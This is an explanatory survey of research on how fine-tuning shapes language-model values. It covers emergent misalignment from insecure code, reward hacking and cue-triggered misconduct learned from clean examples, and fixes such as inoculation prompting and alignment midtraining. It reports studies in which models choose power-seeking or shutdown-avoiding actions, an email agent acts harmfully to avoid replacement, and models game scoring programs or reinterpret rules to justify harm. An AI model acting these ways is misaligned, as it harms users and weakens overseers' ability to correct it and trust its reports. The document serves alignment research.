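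These results support the part of Turner's plan in which every task ends at a diamond, since repeating a feature strengthened its value and held back competing features. But the same process would strengthen any other feature the tasks shared, including one the trainer had overlooked, so an early mistake could also persist.

Brown and Young's agents also generalized more by shape than by colour, unlike Langosco and colleagues' agent with the yellow gem, so a designer can't assume either feature will dominate. Because both stages were the same length, the experiment does not show whether an early goal would persist through a much longer second stage.

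## Teaching language models which values to extend

Developers fine-tune an assistant on a limited set of examples and hope it will behave well in conversations those examples don't cover. If every good answer in the training set is both accurate and confident, an assistant that corrects a user's mistake may have learned to tell the truth, to sound knowledgeable, or just to correct mistakes of that kind. All three fit the training set, so what the assistant learned is as ambiguous as the CoinRun agent's goal.

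### From insecure code to broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, which users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

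Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misconduct on the standard test questions. Since the answers in the second control were identical to those in the original dataset, the answers alone can't explain the misconduct. Betley and colleagues suggested that the users' requests can account for the insecure code, so a model need not learn from it that the assistant means harm.

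How often the misconduct appears depends heavily on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, no more than about 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When the prompt told the models to format their answers as a piece of Python text, the rates rose to 25.0 and 43.3 per cent. With this format, the rates reached 22.3 and 31.2 per cent even when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. Training on the legitimate requests did not fully protect GPT-4.1 either. When the questions came with a similar note about preparing a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

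Rewards can lead to similar misconduct. If the program that scores a model's work has a flaw, the model may earn rewards by exploiting the flaw instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that when models learned to reward hack in Anthropic's training environments, they also became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up outside a company's production system in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

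The examples don't even have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became misaligned. Few designers would have guessed that training a model to express odd taste in music would make it hostile to people.

The effect can also depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples appeared to erase the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were similar, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules for one narrow task, hoping to teach it without the broad misconduct. They found no strong example of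 a schedule that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better aligned.

### Clean examples that teach a hidden cue

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding good examples to offset bad ones can make matters worse. In one harmless experiment, they trained a small language model on examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that had gone out of use since the 1830s. When Michael later asked about other things, only 8.1 per cent of the model's answers sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. The researchers then added many examples in which other users asked the same question and received names still in use. The figure for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent, while other users rarely got such answers.

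The same thing happened with misconduct. A model trained only on examples of reward hacking, each with a particular instruction, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time when the instruction was present. Adding clean examples without the instruction raised the rate to 15.7 per cent. Without the instruction, the model's answers were about as safe as those of an untrained copy, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

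Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model much like the two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first input stands for the cue, such as the name Michael, and the second for the task, such as naming birds. The task input is three times as large because the task affects far more of the text than a single name. Each bad example is (1, 3) with a target of 1, where 1 means the unwanted behaviour. Training on these alone gives the weights (0.1, 0.3), so the model mostly associates the behaviour with the task. In an unrelated conversation that contains the cue, the input is (1, 0) and the output is only 0.1.

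A clean example has the task without the cue, so it is (0, 3) with a target of 0. Only the weights (1, 0) fit both kinds of example. The output for the cue in an unrelated conversation is now 1, even though the clean examples did not contain the cue, because they ruled out the task as the explanation and left only the cue.

The contrast objects in the toddlers' lessons worked the same way: they ruled out colour and texture, which left shape. Whether such examples help depends on which feature they leave for the learner to use. A designer who adds good answers to bad ones may want the model to learn "don't do this", but if some cue distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones, the rule "do this only when you see the cue" fits the data better.

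The clean examples had to resemble the bad ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean examples with general instructions, the rate of misaligned answers was 9.7 per cent, and with mathematics problems it was 6.0 per cent, no higher than with the bad examples alone. Most of these experiments used small models, and the regression model doesn't explain why a large enough set of bad examples can sometimes teach the cue without any clean ones. Still, the experiments show that a developer can't always judge whether a set of examples is safe by inspecting it separately from the rest of the data.

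Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

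Good examples worked better when they came after the bad ones than when they were mixed in with them. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the Python format, compared with more than 20 per cent for the mixtures. This suggests that order matters a lot, but Dubiński and colleagues did not set out to compare orders, and the amounts of training may have differed.

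### Accounting for bad behaviour in advance

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The trainer removes the instruction after training. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost always answered in English after training but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

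Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, so the Spanish examples create little pressure to change how it answers in general. This resembles gradient starvation, with the instruction acting as the easy feature that removes the error. Two further results support this explanation. An instruction that did not describe the unwanted behaviour failed to prevent it, and one that relied on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

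The method also worked on emergent misalignment. A single instruction describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced misconduct after training on insecure code, reward hacking or odd tastes, and the models still learned the narrow task. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), inoculation reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's production training.

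However, an instruction like the one in Clarke and colleagues' experiment on reward hacking, known as an inoculation prompt, can itself become a cue, since it sets the bad examples apart from everything else the model has seen. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on 90 examples in which the assistant's answers matched details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question had the same format as the training examples. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never gave that name when the instruction was absent, but nearly always did when it was present. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often led them to give the name.

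Inoculation is a curriculum only in a loose sense, because the answers and their order stay the same. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, alters the learner instead. Researchers find the part of the model's internal activity that represents an unwanted concept and remove it during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without using that concept. They must know which concept might cause trouble and locate it in the network, much as the trainer in Turner's plan must recognise the diamond feature.

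Riché and colleagues compared several methods in nine experiments, each with one trait to keep and another to suppress. On average, concept ablation offered a worse trade-off between these goals than their own method, which attaches a temporary component that already has the unwanted trait and discards it after training. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and the margins of error were wide. Concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting when a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait.

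### Reading about well-behaved AI

A simpler curriculum changes the text a model is trained on before fine-tuning. Much of what people write about AI describes systems that deceive or defy their makers, and a model might learn from this how an AI is supposed to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixes of text. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but would help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown.

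| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the added documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, while filtered text rarely shows an AI facing such a choice. This makes the documents more like the informative examples in a cue-conflict lesson than like general praise of AI.

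The effect persisted after all the models had the same fine-tuning on conversations and human preferences, which included examples of safe behaviour. When the models were then prompted to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

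The documents still worked when they were added late in pretraining. Without that prompt, the fine-tuned model that had been trained on them throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time. A fine-tuned model trained on about a tenth as many, all in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, did so 15.2 per cent of the time. This counts against the idea that a preference has to form at the start of training, and it means developers can add the documents to an existing model.

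Most of the scenarios in these tests involved situations that Tice and colleagues had also covered in the training documents, and the models only had to pick one of two options. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when a model was later trained on narrow bad examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, on Tice and colleagues' documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, documents about well-behaved AI still led to better choices than documents about misbehaving AI, though by a smaller margin. In more realistic conversations, both kinds of document had similar effects, and neither made a significant difference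 overall when the model acted as an agent. The experiment included no safety training, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect.

### One set of examples, two motives

Tice and colleagues' documents encouraged good behaviour directly. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues used documents to determine what a model learned from later examples. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that said the assistant had these preferences because it liked affordable things, and the other on documents that said it was because it liked American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

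This is a dax experiment with values, in which only the earlier documents distinguished the two motives. Models given the documents without fine-tuning on the cheese examples showed a weaker effect, so the full effect required both.

Li and colleagues then wrote documents explaining why an AI should not cling to its own survival. They tested models acting as a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent this. The documents and fine-tuning together reduced harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent.

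Explaining the reasons for rules also helped. Models given only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, and one did so in 20 per cent of cases. Adding explanations cut that rate to 2 per cent, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12 per cent.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested the limits of this kind of preparation using models that assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, which doesn't mention price. Others trained on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

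When the motives conflicted, the models mostly followed the one they had read about. But Baines and colleagues also ran a version in which 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, favoured the opposite motive:

| Documents read first | Followed that motive after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest price | 92% | 46% |

A few informative examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, probably because only the opposing examples gave the model errors to correct. A similar share of informative examples had been enough to redirect the CoinRun agent, but those examples were correct, whereas these represent a designer's mistakes. The charter model also kept endorsing the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

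The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following choices by 34 percentage points when the model learned to imitate correct answers to the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when it learned from rewards without written reasoning. With written reasoning, a model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

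Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the models learned those five whether or not they had read about the charter. Reading about it raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, fine-tuning models on some of its rules made them less likely to follow the others. These results are weakest for situations that developers can't demonstrate, which are the main reason developers want the documents.

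### Predicting which values change together

A designer who teaches a model one value also needs to know what else will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study such side effects, Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 of these values and measured how each copy's adherence to all 66 changed.

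They repeated this with four base models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Olmo and Qwen families, and used two training methods. In one, the model learned from 4,000 pairs of answers, and in each pair one answer followed the value more closely than the other. In the other, the model imitated answers that all followed the value, given in response to up to 5,000 prompts.

The measurements came from 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions, so each scenario was a cue-conflict test for values. Suppose the original model acts on a value in a share *a* of the relevant scenarios, and the trained model does so in a share *a*′. The effect of training is

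(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the share rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

If training on patience raises a model's honest choices from 60 to 80 per cent, it closes half of the gap to 100 per cent, so the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If honest choices instead fall from 60 to 30 per cent, the score is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. Training consistently strengthened the value it targeted.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the effects on the other values before any training. Their simplest method used a language model to turn a written description of each value into a list of numbers, and counted two values as similar if their numbers were similar. This similarity hardly predicted the measured effect of one value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.05.

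Comparing examples of behaviour worked much better, even with the same tool for turning text into numbers. The best methods used the model's internal activity and reached a correlation of 0.45. One of them, persona vectors, records the average difference in that activity between answers that follow a value and answers that go against it. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because a similarity score is the same in both directions, while training on patience may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects patience.

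A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, so most of what determines these side effects is still unexplained. The figure for descriptions may also slightly understate how well they predict side effects, because Liu and colleagues had removed duplicates from their list, and descriptions would presumably work best for values that are nearly synonymous. But a designer doesn't need a prediction method to see that two synonymous values will change together.

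Descriptions were no better at predicting how well values work as a set. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on six randomly chosen values each, then inserted a response that violated those values into the conversation. Models were more likely to return to their values when the six had similar persona vectors (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation between similar descriptions and returning to the values was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

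The internal similarities were much the same across models (average correlation 0.84), so a map made with one model may be useful for another. Liu and colleagues used persona vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups: personal relationships, careful work, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. These groups were better than two existing classifications at predicting which values had similar training effects.

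Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with descriptions in *Steerable by Design*, using a different method. They built a language model with a separate input for features of the text it is about to write, and trained it from the start to rely on that input, so that a user can steer the model by switching features on or off. This changes the network and its training objective, so it is more than a curriculum. To find the right features for a request, they first matched a one-sentence description of the behaviour against descriptions of the features. The resulting settings had a similarity of only 0.03 to settings derived from examples. The similarity rose to 0.41 after the system learned a correction from other concepts.

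Descriptions can still be useful as training material. Li and colleagues' documents worked because the model trained on an explanation of how particular preferences followed from a value. But Liu and colleagues found that designers can't reliably judge from the wording alone which values belong together. If someone tries to teach honesty by writing a careful definition and collecting examples that fit it, the definition gives almost no evidence about whether the model will also become more candid about its own mistakes.

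Before training begins, the designer could get better evidence by collecting answers that follow each value and answers that violate it, then comparing the internal activity they produce in the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The comparison can suggest which side effects to look for but would miss many of them, so the designer would still have to train the model and test it on cases where the values conflict.
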